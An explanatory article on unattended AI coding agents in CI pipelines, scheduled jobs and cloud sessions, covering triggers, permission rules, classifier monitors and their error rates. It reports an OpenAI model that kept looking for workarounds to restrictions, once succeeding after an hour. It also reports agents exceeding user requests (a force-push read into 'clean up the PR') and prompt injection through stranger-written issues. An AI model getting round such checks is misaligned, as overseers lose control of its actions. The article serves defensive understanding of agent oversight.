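# Unattended AI agent runs in CI pipelines, scheduled jobs and cloud sessions

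## What an unattended run is and which approvals it removes

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call. The tool might be a command line, a browser or an API (an interface through which programs send each other requests). A developer can use an agent interactively, watching each step. In an unattended run, nobody is present during the run to answer questions or approve actions, and people see the result afterwards. A trigger such as a new bug report, a scheduled time or a monitoring alert starts the run, and the agent continues until it finishes or gives up.

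OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic all released products for unattended agent runs in 2025. The products differ considerably in which decisions they leave to a person, and a small example makes the differences easier to see.

### A bug fixed overnight

Suppose a web shop's invoices charge for delivery twice. The shop's source code is in a repository, a shared folder that keeps every past version of every file. Customers get the version on the main branch. Anyone who wants to change the code first creates another branch, a parallel line of versions, and works there without changing the main one.

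Suppose a developer logs a bug that a customer reported in the evening, then goes home. At 2am, a schedule starts an agent, which copies the repository to a fresh machine, finds the faulty function, changes two lines on a new branch and adds a test. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before they reach the main branch. It marks the pull request as a draft, meaning it is not yet ready for review. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) gives nearly the same case as its sample instruction, which tells the agent to take the top bug at 2am each night, attempt a fix and open a draft.

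Opening it sets off continuous integration (CI), the service that automatically builds and tests each change. The shop keeps its repository on GitHub, where this service is called GitHub Actions. A team describes a workflow in a text file as one or more jobs, and each job runs its steps in order on a new virtual machine. Some jobs need secrets, the passwords and keys that open other systems. GitHub says in its primer on Actions that it encrypts secrets and makes them available only to workflows on default or protected branches.

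At nine the developer reads the pull request, sees that the tests pass and merges the two new lines into the main branch. Deployment, which puts the new version on the servers customers use, may need another click. The sample deployment job in GitHub's primer starts whenever new code lands on the main branch. When a team copies that job, customers see the new invoices as soon as it finishes. If the invoices turn out worse than before, the team rolls back to the previous version.

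CI jobs ran unattended at night long before language models. An ordinary job runs commands that a person wrote in advance and a colleague could read. An agent chooses its commands during the run, after reading the bug report and the code, so nobody has seen them when the run starts.

### Live approval, and what happens without it

Interactive tools deal with this through live approval, in which a person says yes or no to a single action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode in which the program stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. If the developer had fixed the invoice bug during the day, she would have approved the edit, then the test run, and perhaps refused a command to install a package she had never heard of. She would have judged each exact action before it had any effect, while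 her intention was fresh in her mind.

When an unattended run reaches an action that would normally need a person's approval, no one is there to give it. The run can stop, the software can refuse the action, or the action can go ahead. Claude Code can do any of these, depending on how a team starts it.

Stopping is the most cautious choice. A script can pass the agent's permission requests to another program, and the run then waits for that program's answer. A scheduled run in Anthropic's cloud continues after a single blocked action, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, a prompt appears in the session, which Anthropic says stays there until someone answers. For the invoice bug, this is safe but nearly useless, because the developer doesn't see the question from ten past two until nine.

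Scripted runs mostly refuse unapproved actions instead. By default, a Claude Code run started from a script begins in Manual mode, and any call that needs approval fails unless a rule or a program has approved it. Anthropic also provides an option for scheduled jobs that tells the model nobody can approve the request and that it should not retry. The run then continues without the action, so the job may end with the work half done, and its status may not show this. Anthropic's cloud lists a scheduled run as succeeded if the session ended without reporting a failure. Blocked network requests and work the agent could not complete appear only in the transcript.

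Before an unattended run, someone must decide how the agent's actions will be approved. A team can list permitted commands, accept all file edits, turn off almost all approval prompts, or have a second model check actions during the run. In every case, the person decides about a kind of action without seeing the specific command.

Besides the prompts about single actions, a scripted run of Claude Code skips the dialog about whether to trust the folder and the separate approval for each outside tool server. Unless the team uses a stripped-down "bare" mode, the run executes the scripts that the repository's settings attach to it and connects to the servers they list, even in a folder nobody has marked as trusted. The option for scheduled jobs also removes the tool the agent uses to ask the user questions. If the agent doesn't know whether delivery counts before or after tax, for example, it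 has to guess or leave that part alone.

Interactive use doesn't always involve frequent approvals, however. In recent versions of Claude Code, terminal sessions start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the person. On default settings, a developer's own session can now do more without a person's approval than a scripted run can. Scheduled cloud runs normally start in auto mode too.

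### Three settings

An agent in a CI job runs on the CI service's machine, with the permissions and secrets that its workflow grants. Anthropic offers one such agent, Claude Code Action, as a building block for custom workflows. It announced background tasks through GitHub Actions alongside its Claude 4 models on May 22, 2025, at a launch that the programmer Simon Willison covered in *Live blog* (2025). GitHub has a variant called agentic workflows, in which a team writes the task in plain language and the software compiles it into an ordinary Actions workflow. The agent's step has a default time limit of 20 minutes, compared with six hours for a standard job.

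A scheduled agent works from a task that someone wrote once and saved. Developers could already build this with cron, the standard Unix timer, as Anthropic acknowledged when it launched routines, now called scheduled tasks, as a research preview on April 14, 2026. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes a similar feature for its Copilot agent, with hourly, daily or weekly runs. It gives the example of an agent that checks for failing tests each night, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. Events can also trigger runs in both products, so "scheduled" loosely covers any work that someone sets up once and leaves to repeat.

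In a cloud session, a person hands over a task and leaves the agent to work. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced the first such product from a large company on May 16, 2025. Each task ran in its own isolated environment and typically took between 1 and 30 minutes. At launch, users could watch the agent work but could not redirect it, so they had no way to approve individual actions. Three days later, GitHub (2025) opened a preview of Copilot coding agent, to which a developer assigns an issue as she would to a colleague. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent is now generally available* (2025) announced the full release on September 25. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* (2025) came out as a preview on October 20, 2025, and has been generally available under the name "cloud sessions" since September 2026. Willison (2025), in *Claude Code for web*, classed it as an "asynchronous coding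 agent" much like Codex and Google's Jules.

A cloud session is unattended only while the user is away. In the current version, Anthropic lets the user check on the session from a phone, send new instructions, or answer a pending question, as long as the session's environment has not expired.

CI pipelines, scheduled jobs and cloud sessions share much of their machinery. Copilot's cloud agent runs on GitHub Actions, and Anthropic's scheduled tasks are full cloud sessions started by a trigger. The useful difference is how recently a person thought about the task. Someone who hands over a bug in the evening knows which bug the agent will work on, while someone who wrote a nightly instruction in March does not know what it will be applied to in October.

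### Six points at which a person can still decide

Live approval is one decision among several on the way from a bug report to a running system. In order, they are:

1. Configuring the workflow. Someone writes the task description, picks the triggers, and grants tools, secrets and network access. A GitHub Actions workflow takes effect only from the default branch, which gives colleagues a chance to review it. A Copilot automation sits outside the repository's files and is private to its creator, so that even the repository's administrators cannot see it, though they can read the sessions it starts.

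2. Starting the run. Whoever assigns an issue to Copilot makes this decision afresh each time, and GitHub allows it only to people with write access to the repository. With a schedule, one person makes it once for every later run.

3. Approving single actions. This is live approval, and the only point of the six that an unattended run gives up by definition.

4. Accepting the output. A person looks at what the agent produced and decides whether it should go any further. Copilot cannot mark its own draft as ready for review, and by default GitHub does not even run the CI workflows on it until someone with write access has reviewed the code and clicked a button.

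5. Merging. Platforms can enforce a merge gate, the set of approvals and passing tests that a pull request needs before anyone can merge it. GitHub bars Copilot from approving or merging pull requests, and bars the person who asked for a pull request from approving it. Anthropic's scheduled tasks push their work to a separate branch unless the instructions name another one, and leave it to the repository's own rules to block a push that should not happen.

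6. Deploying or rolling back. Someone releases the merged version to customers, or withdraws it.

A team can combine several of these approvals into one. If every merge deploys automatically, as in GitHub's sample job, the person who merges also releases to customers, even if she isn't thinking about the release. If the team also lets software merge whatever passes the tests, no person accepts the output or decides to release it. A scheduled agent in such a repository could pick up a bug from the tracker and release a fix to customers with no human decision after the configuration.

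### The case for it, and the worry

The practical argument for unattended runs is mostly that they free the developer's attention. If a task takes the agent twenty minutes and the developer has to stay for the prompts, she can do little else meanwhile, and she can hardly supervise ten tasks at once. OpenAI recommends giving well-scoped tasks to several agents at the same time, and reports that its own engineers mostly use Codex for repetitive jobs such as renaming, refactoring and writing tests, which would otherwise break their concentration. Unattended runs can also work at night, when developers are away. In one of Anthropic's examples, a monitoring alert starts a run, the agent traces the error to recent changes, and a draft fix is ready before the on-call engineer opens the page. These are the vendors' accounts of their own products, but the volume of use also suggests that developers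 find the agents useful. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) counted 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents up to June 22, 2025.

Many of the actions a developer approves during a live coding session do no harm if they are wrong. A bad edit on a separate branch doesn't reach customers, and the developer who finds it in the morning can discard the branch. If the work really stays on the branch, one careful review of the finished change may be more useful than thirty quick approval decisions during the run.

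During an unattended run, an agent can send data to an outside address, post a message or write to a connected service, and rejecting the pull request the next morning doesn't undo any of these actions. By default, Anthropic's scheduled tasks can write to all of the user's connected services, and whatever the agent does there appears under the user's name. GitHub's own list of risks includes leaks of sensitive information and prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction. A developer at the keyboard might notice a strange command that came from a doctored bug report, but an unattended run relies on its settings to block it.

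Unattended runs also move work to the later decisions. When OpenAI launched Codex, it called it "essential" for users to manually review and validate all the agent's code before integrating or executing it. Li and colleagues describe one developer who submitted 164 agent pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 of their own in three years. Reviewing all of that code, as OpenAI asked, would have meant reading more than fifty pull requests a day.

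## Triggers, schedules and standing instructions

In the web shop, a schedule started the run that fixed the invoices. The customer's bug report could have started it straight away, and so could a developer's comment, a failed test or a monitoring alert. The trigger affects who can start a run, whose permissions the agent uses and what text it reads before it acts.

*GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 6,040 of GitHub's agentic workflows between June 23 and September 21, 2026, and 79% of the workflows had run on a schedule. Scheduled runs produced only 45% of the logs, because events can fire much more often than a timer. The average scheduled workflow produced about 53 logs in those 90 days, while the 59 workflows started by `pull_request_target`, one of GitHub's triggers for proposed changes, averaged about 1,250 each.

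Events often start a workflow without starting its agent. About two-thirds of the log archives the researchers downloaded were empty, and nearly all of the 2,900 empty ones they checked came from runs in which every job was skipped. A filter had probably rejected those events before any input reached the model.

### What each trigger lets in

On a public GitHub repository, anyone with an account can normally open an issue or write a comment. Changing the code requires write access, which GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* recommends for people who actively push to a project. An agent in a workflow gets its permissions from the workflow run, not from the person who triggered it. GitHub gives each run a temporary key, the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and the workflow's settings determine what the key can do and which secrets the run receives. A stranger's bug report can therefore start a run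 with permission to change far more than the stranger could.

When a new issue triggers a run, the agent usually receives the issue's title and description, both of which a stranger may have written. A team can instead set a GitHub workflow to start when someone adds a particular label, such as "bug", so that a project member first decides whether the agent should act on the stranger's text. An optional setting also locks the issue during the run to prevent other people from changing it.

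People also use comments to talk to each other, so an agent that answered every comment would be a nuisance. After complaints from users, GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent* that Copilot would respond only to comments that mention @copilot and come from someone with write access. This limits who can instruct Copilot, but an instruction may still refer to text someone else wrote. If a developer writes "@copilot fix this" under a stranger's bug report, the agent has to work from the stranger's description.

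Pull requests bring in code as well as text. Outside contributors usually work in a fork, their own copy of the repository, and propose changes from there. Under GitHub's ordinary `pull_request` trigger, a run for a fork gets a read-only key and no secrets, according to awesome-copilot's *Triggers and Privilege* (2026). Under `pull_request_target`, the run gets a key with write access, and anyone with a fork can start one. GitHub's agentic workflows ignore forks under the ordinary trigger unless a team lists the ones it trusts, according to GitHub's *Triggers*. When a pull request starts one of Anthropic's scheduled tasks, the agent normally starts from the proposed code, so it reads files that the contributor may have changed.

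A failed build can also start an agent, for example to diagnose the failure. The person who pushed the faulty code then triggers the run, perhaps without knowing it. The agent reads the error log, which can contain anything the tested code prints. To keep outsiders from starting the agent this way, GitHub's compiler adds a check that the build belongs to the same repository and did not come from a fork. The compiler also warns teams that have not limited which branches can start the agent.

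A scheduled run starts without anyone requesting it, so its authority comes from whoever set up the schedule. A scheduled Anthropic task acts under its creator's name and receives the saved prompt as its assignment. Anthropic specifies that the saved prompt cannot count as consent to particular actions during the run, because the user isn't there to give it. Material the agent looks up during the run, such as the night's bug reports, can still come from strangers.

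Alerts usually arrive through an API. Anthropic gives each task its own web address and a secret token, and anyone who holds the token can start the task and send text with the request. The model receives this text in a block marked as untrusted, with a warning not to follow instructions inside it unless the saved prompt says to. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, accepts incidents from the alerting service PagerDuty and requests from other programs. Even a genuine alert can contain text written by a stranger. For example, if a web shop crashes on a strange delivery address, the error message may include whatever the customer typed.

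### Who may start a run

By default, GitHub's agentic workflows run only for people with write access or a higher role, according to Libre-Chip's copy of the workflows' reference file. A team can change the setting to "all" and can also name bots that may start runs.

In a search of nearly 197,000 active repositories, *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) found 9,265 current workflow files that run or configure a coding agent, mostly to review changes or sort issues. Among the workflows that start from issues or comments, 85% restrict who can trigger them. Only 55% of the 327 workflows that use `pull_request_target` do, although outsiders can activate that trigger and its runs may have access to secrets. These percentages are approximate because the researchers' software infers the restrictions from the text of the files.

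Letting anyone start a run can be useful. A popular open-source project gets many of its bug reports from strangers, so an agent that sorts only the maintainers' own reports would save little work. GitHub's *Example* of automated maintenance limits how often a user can start a workflow, such as five runs in an hour, so that a flood of issues doesn't use up the budget. But a rate limit does little against a single malicious issue. Any account could start the issue-sorting agent for Cline, a coding tool, and attackers exploited this in early 2026.

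Write-access rules also provide less protection than they seem to, because they restrict who can start a run but not whose text the agent reads. A stranger can't start the web shop's 2am agent, but may well decide what it works on by filing a convincing bug report. For the same reason, we can't conclude from the popularity of schedules that most agents are safe from outsiders.

A team can also filter what the agent reads. In one run preserved in *GH-AWTrace*, an agent for the OpenFeature project tried to read an issue it was supposed to sort, but an "integrity policy" withheld the text. The agent reported that it could not do the job, which is safe but leaves the issue for someone else to sort.

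### Scheduled runs and their defaults

GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all offer scheduled agents. GitHub also lists Google's Gemini as an option for agentic workflows, alongside Claude, Codex and the default, Copilot, so teams can run Gemini on a schedule too.

The products differ in where the agent runs and whose accounts it uses. OpenAI's *Automations* describes scheduled Codex runs in a project on the user's own machine, which must be switched on at the time, as Simplified Guide points out. The user can give the agent a separate working copy of the code or let it edit the files they are working on. Cursor's *Automations* run in the cloud, and a team can have them act through a shared service account. An Anthropic task depends on one person's accounts. If that person's GitHub connection expires, the task skips its runs and turns itself off after 72 hours.

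| Feature | Where it runs | How often | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub agentic workflows | GitHub Actions | Every 5 minutes at most | A "daily" task gets a fixed time that the compiler picks |
| GitHub Copilot automations | GitHub Actions | Hourly, daily or weekly | Private to the creator |
| Anthropic scheduled tasks | Anthropic's cloud | Hourly at most | All connected services on, internet access limited to an approved list |
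| Anthropic desktop tasks | User's computer | Preset times | The user's own permission settings |
| OpenAI Codex automations | User's computer | Preset or custom times | The user's own sandbox settings |
| Cursor Automations | Cursor's cloud | Preset or custom times | No repository for timed runs unless the user picks one |

Scheduled runs in the desktop products reuse settings that the user may have chosen for supervised work. With OpenAI's read-only setting, a scheduled agent's attempts to edit files or use the network fail. A developer who had given Codex full access for a supervised session would also be giving it to the nightly run.

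GitHub lets a team set a date after which a scheduled agent workflow stops running. If the team gives a period such as "seven days" instead, recompiling the workflow restarts that period. A workflow can also skip a run when a search finds matching items, for example when yesterday's report is still open. GitHub recommends matching the number of runs to the time people have to review them, and says that maintainers who found the default pace too high slowed the agent down and kept it running.

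### What standing instructions contain

Standing instructions are the text that an agent follows on every triggered run. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,248 files of such instructions, written for GitHub's agentic workflows and drawn from 276 repositories. Each file has a block of settings at the top, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The instructions have a median length of 556.5 words, and 62.1% of the files also include blocks of code.

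Two of the researchers read a random sample and sorted the instructions into ten types. The shares below are for the 288 files they could label.

| Type | Share of files | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 97.6% | The work itself, such as diagnosing a failure |
| Output | 95.8% | Where the result goes, such as a new issue |
| Constraint | 93.8% | Limits on scope, time or cost, and standards of quality |
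| Process | 93.4% | The order of steps, and what to do if one fails |
| Resource | 89.9% | Tools and places to find information |
| Context | 84.7% | Background on the project or subject |
| Evaluation | 70.1% | Checks on the work |
| Example | 68.1% | Templates and sample cases |
| Communication | 63.9% | Tone, role and telling readers that a machine wrote the text |
| Safety | 25.0% | Isolation, confidential data, security flaws and untrusted text |

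Only 27 of the 288 files (9.4%) address prompt injection. One, from Microsoft's Azure, tells the agent to treat issues and comments as untrusted and never to carry out arbitrary instructions in them. The researchers labelled only the written instructions, so they would have missed any protections a team put in the settings. They also didn't test whether a warning like Azure's changes what an agent does.

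Firm limits are better placed in settings than in instructions, because software enforces settings whatever the model does. A workflow for ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's web framework, limits the agent to one comment in both its instructions and its settings, so the agent cannot post a second comment even if it ignores the instructions. A rule such as "ask the owner if you are unsure" is harder to turn into a setting, so the team has to rely on the model to follow it.

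Teams revise these files. Among 348 files with at least 120 days between their first and last observed changes, 78.2% still received edits in their fourth month. The share for all files is probably lower, because this sample leaves out any file that a team wrote once and never changed again.

The later edits also mostly changed settings, such as schedules and permissions, and teams seldom rewrote the task. The share of changes that affected only the settings rose from 36.7% in the first month to 71.7% by the fourth. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 44% of repositories lose all their detected agent workflows within a year, though some may only have moved them to a place the software doesn't search.

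Sometimes the instructions are written by someone outside the project. Of the 365 projects whose files Khelifi and colleagues collected, 108 (29.6%) used instructions from another repository in at least one workflow. If that repository's maintainers change the text, the new version can reach the project the next time someone updates and recompiles the workflow. The researchers advise teams to pin the exact version they use and read any changes before recompiling, as they would with other outside software.

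### The dotnet/runtime loop

An agent can also help write its own instructions. Khelifi and colleagues describe three connected workflows in dotnet/runtime, the repository for the core of Microsoft's .NET platform. The first agent investigates failed tests every 12 hours and files issues about them. The second reads those issues, attempts repairs and opens draft pull requests, or asks the responsible people for help if it can't work out a fix. The third runs daily, reviews what the other two produced and how the maintainers responded, and opens a draft pull request with proposed edits to the instructions.

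In one case, the second agent tried to change a platform-specific cryptography test, and its attempt was rejected. The third agent then proposed a rule that such failures should go to the experts on that code. It failed to upload the change, so it left the proposal as an issue. The rule went through review in a pull request and reached the main branch on July 29, 2026.

People therefore decide whether to accept a repair and whether to change the instructions. They don't approve issues before the first agent files them or choose which ones the second agent reads. This division seems sensible for .NET, since a poor issue wastes some reading time, while a poor repair could affect everyone who uses the platform. But reviewers have to treat an instruction change as seriously as a code change, because it will affect every later run.

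*GH-AWTrace* describes a similar arrangement in Azure's developer tools, where a weekly agent reads reviewers' comments and turns recurring requests into proposed rules for Copilot. In August 2026 the agent examined 49 pull requests, and its suggestions included removing passwords from web addresses before printing them in logs. The repository's settings stopped it from opening a pull request, so it saved the patch for a maintainer, who refined and merged it.

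### How runs can start other runs

When one agent's output starts another, the second agent reads text that a model wrote, and that text may quote a stranger. Agents can also trigger runs in an endless loop. If a workflow runs whenever the code changes, and its agent changes the code, each run will start the next and the bill will keep growing unless a safeguard stops the loop.

GitHub prevents this by not starting new workflows for most events that a workflow causes with its standard `GITHUB_TOKEN`, according to *Triggering a workflow*. If an agent adds a "bug" label with that token, a second agent set to run on that label doesn't start. Tests on a pull request that a workflow opens or updates wait for someone to approve them, as tests on Copilot's draft pull requests normally do. A workflow can always start another with an explicit command.

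Teams can lift the restriction by giving the workflow a different key, such as a developer's personal access token. The agent's label then starts the second workflow, and the tests on its pull requests run without the click. GitHub documents this method for starting one workflow from another. Swapping the key also removes the protection against loops, even if the developer only wants the tests to run.

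The dotnet/runtime agents are linked without any of this. The first agent opens an issue, and the second starts on its own timer and finds the issue in the repository. GitHub's rule applies to events, so it doesn't block this handoff, in which the new issue doesn't trigger the second agent. Whether or not the three linked workflows amount to one agent, work passes from one to the next without a person starting each step.

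Separate timers at least limit the loop's pace, because the first agent runs twice a day no matter how many issues the others produce. A team that wants a person to approve each run can use GitHub's manual approval setting, which holds the workflow until a reviewer lets it start.

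## Permission rules and automated checks during a run

Once the web shop's 2am run has started, the agent may try to install a package, run the tests or push its branch. Nobody is awake to approve these actions, so software has to allow or block them. The team can also cap the run's length and cost.

### Lists of allowed and forbidden actions

A team can write rules that allow or forbid actions by matching a tool's name or the start of a command. For the invoice bug, it might allow `npm test`, which runs the tests, and forbid `git push`. The software compares each proposed action with the rules and either runs it or refuses it. Claude Code checks the forbidden list first, so a forbidden command stays blocked even in the mode that skips all prompts, according to Anthropic.

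Anthropic suggests the `dontAsk` mode for locked-down CI runs. The agent can read the project's files, run a built-in set of read-only commands and do whatever else the team has allowed. Any other action fails immediately, including using the tool for asking the user a question, so the run never waits for user input.

A script can have Claude Code list refused actions, such as installing a package that the tests needed, in its final result. In the morning, the developer can read the list, add a rule for any action they want to allow, and resume the same session.

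A single space can change what a rule allows. In Claude Code, `git diff *` allows only `git diff` and its options, but `git diff*` also allows a different command, `git diff-index`. More often, the problem is that people write rules that are far too broad. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" allows anything a Python program can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026. It counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who have rules for Python and similar interpreters, which it treats as essentially equivalent.

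OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) mentions one settings file that always allowed Codex to start a second Codex with every check turned off.

Codex relies less on lists of commands and more on a sandbox, an isolated area with limits on files and network access. The agent can act freely inside the sandbox but asks for approval before doing anything outside it. For scripted runs, OpenAI's *Command line options* recommends setting approvals to `never`, so that the sandbox's limits determine what the agent can do. By default, a scripted run can only read files, according to onlinetool.cc's *Non-interactive mode*, a copy of OpenAI's manual from 2025.

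GitHub builds the limits into Copilot's cloud agent. The agent's changes can go to only one branch, and it can't run `git push` itself. Whoever creates an automation chooses its tools. Before the agent completes a pull request, GitHub scans the new code for security flaws, passwords and dangerous dependencies, and the agent tries to fix what the scan finds. These scans would catch a password in the invoice code, but they don't check the commands the agent ran while writing it.

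### Modes that skip the prompts

Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode runs nearly every action immediately. It still blocks forbidden commands and checks for a few disastrous deletions, such as erasing the user's home directory. In a terminal, Claude Code shows a prompt for such a deletion with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, it refuses the command and the agent continues. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses any more such deletions without asking.

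Codex has a similar option, `--yolo`, which turns off both approvals and the sandbox, leaving little except the model's training to prevent a harmful action. OpenAI intends it only for environments that the team has secured by other means, and Anthropic recommends its own version only on isolated machines without internet access.

These modes are popular because the agent never gets stuck for lack of permission. Anthropic says 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, admitted that he still mostly worked this way and felt "incredibly guilty about it". Both companies restrict these modes in some places. OpenAI allows only sandboxed modes in its own Codex settings, and Anthropic's cloud sessions ignore a repository's settings file if it is set to skip the prompts. Without this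 rule, anyone who could change that file could turn off the checks for every later run.

### A second model that judges each action

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks actions that might do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) calls this model a classifier. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check, because the team can inspect and undo the edits later. Most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier. Very broad allow rules, such as those for Python, stop applying in auto mode because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

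The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's earlier actions. The software removes the agent's explanations so they can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad command. It also removes the results of tool calls, since a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions. In the March design, the classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with a bias towards blocking. If it chooses to block, it reasons through the case more carefully before making a final decision.

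By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, pull request merges that no person has approved, and force-pushes, which overwrite a branch's history. In March, the default rules also blocked direct pushes to the main branch. Anthropic's current rules allow these pushes unless their content breaks another rule, so a team that wants to prevent them has to protect the branch or add a rule.

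The team can also state limits in the task description. If the description says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would normally allow. But the software doesn't store the limit as a rule, so the limit can be lost when a long conversation is shortened to fit the model's memory. Anthropic recommends a forbidden-command rule for any limit that needs a firm guarantee.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually learns which rule applied and should look for a safer way to continue. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so the developer has to catch any wrong guesses the next morning.

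Anthropic has changed how Claude Code handles repeated blocks in a scripted run, where no user can step in. According to the March post, three blocks in a row or twenty in total ended the process. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. A few mistaken blocks no longer end an overnight run, but an agent that keeps trying to get around a block has more attempts. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate for the classifier in March. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past it, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 61% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one version of a command will often block the next, and Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a refusal.

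OpenAI's equivalent is a separate Codex agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer sees tool results and the agent's visible messages, and can look up missing facts. It therefore has more context than Anthropic's classifier, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. After a refusal, the agent must find a safer method or stop and ask the user. Codex aborts the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

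Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. But the reviewer only handles requests that would otherwise go to a person. If a team sets approvals to `never`, as OpenAI recommends for scripts, no requests reach the reviewer, and only the sandbox and rules restrict a nightly Codex script.

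### How often the second model is wrong

A classifier can let a harmful action through or block a harmless one. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for both.

| Product and test | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real actions by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| Claude Code, real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% missed |
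| Claude Code, synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Claude Code, dangerous commands planted in a study | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Codex, real requests that users had approved | Not stated | 0.9% blocked |
| Codex, synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | Not stated | 9.7% missed |

The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to a nightly bug fix, because it comes from real sessions in which the agent was trying to help and went too far. But it is based on only 52 cases. If we treat them as a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took an instruction to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push.

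Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try prompt injection. According to Anthropic, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. With permission prompts bypassed, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, or fewer than one success in 720 attempts. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models themselves resist these attacks, but very little evidence of how well the classifier works.

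In a separate two-week trial, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier, and Anthropic improved it in response. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw. These attacks were synthetic and more malicious than an ordinary agent's mistakes. All these figures come from the companies selling the products, and none measures unattended runs specifically.

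### What the error rates mean for 1,000 runs

To see what these rates mean in practice, suppose the web shop runs its agent in auto mode 1,000 times. The example uses Anthropic's March figures and the following assumptions:

- Each run sends 20 actions to the classifier, or 20,000 in total.
- One in every 1,000 of those actions is harmful, which makes 20 harmful actions and 19,980 harmless ones.
- The classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's tests.
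- After a block, the agent doesn't try the same thing in another form.

The classifier would then miss 20 × 0.17 = 3.4 harmful actions on average and stop the other 16.6. It would also block 19,980 × 0.004, or about 80, harmless actions. About five in every six blocks would be mistakes, and as many as 80 of the 1,000 runs would have a harmless action blocked.

The first two assumptions are invented, and the number of harmful actions matters most. If one action in 100 were harmful, the classifier would miss 34 harmful actions. If one in 10,000 were, it would miss about one every 3,000 runs. In both cases it would still block about 80 harmless actions. Because the 17% figure is uncertain, the 3.4 misses could be anything from about two to six.

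The total of roughly 97 blocks is at least realistic. Gusto, a payroll software company, told Anthropic that about 10% of its sessions include a block. That figure doesn't show how many of Gusto's blocks were mistakes.

Without the classifier, all 20 harmful actions would go ahead, so auto mode is clearly safer than skipping every check. But a team that can't accept three or four harmful actions in 1,000 runs needs further protection. A short list of allowed commands could stop more of them, but would also block more useful work.

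### Limits on time, turns and spending

A run limit ends a run when a count, such as the number of turns or the amount spent, gets too high. Claude Code has options to limit both, which Mintlify lists as available only in scripted runs. If the agent hands part of its work to a background helper agent, the run normally waits up to ten minutes for it, then stops the helper and discards its partial result. Claude Code also reports each run's cost, but Anthropic warns that this is an estimate and can differ from the bill.

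When an outside program stops a scripted run early, Claude Code leaves the current turn unfinished and records no result for it. The developer can resume the session later, but until then she may find a changed file with no explanation. This does little harm if the run is on a separate branch.

Limits protect mainly against loops and large bills. They apply regardless of what an action does, so an agent can still delete a database in its first minute. They also restrict how many times an agent can try to get past a refusal, which matters more now that repeated blocks no longer end a scripted run.

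### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

An agent can also do something unacceptable through a series of steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes this problem in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept looking for a workaround, and in one case found one after an hour.

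OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behavior, and the company paused internal use of the model. It then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

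OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It gave no error rates, so we can't compare the monitor with the classifiers above. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

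The monitor still relies on a person to respond, so a run that it pauses at night waits until morning. A strict time limit would work without anyone responding. The 20-minute default in GitHub's agentic workflows would have ended the hour-long attempt, but it would also have ended the long tasks for which OpenAI built the model.

### Whether approval prompts protect much

The companies argue that replacing the permission prompts loses little, because people approve them out of habit. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. By themselves, these figures are weak evidence of habit, since most of the actions were probably harmless and deserved approval.

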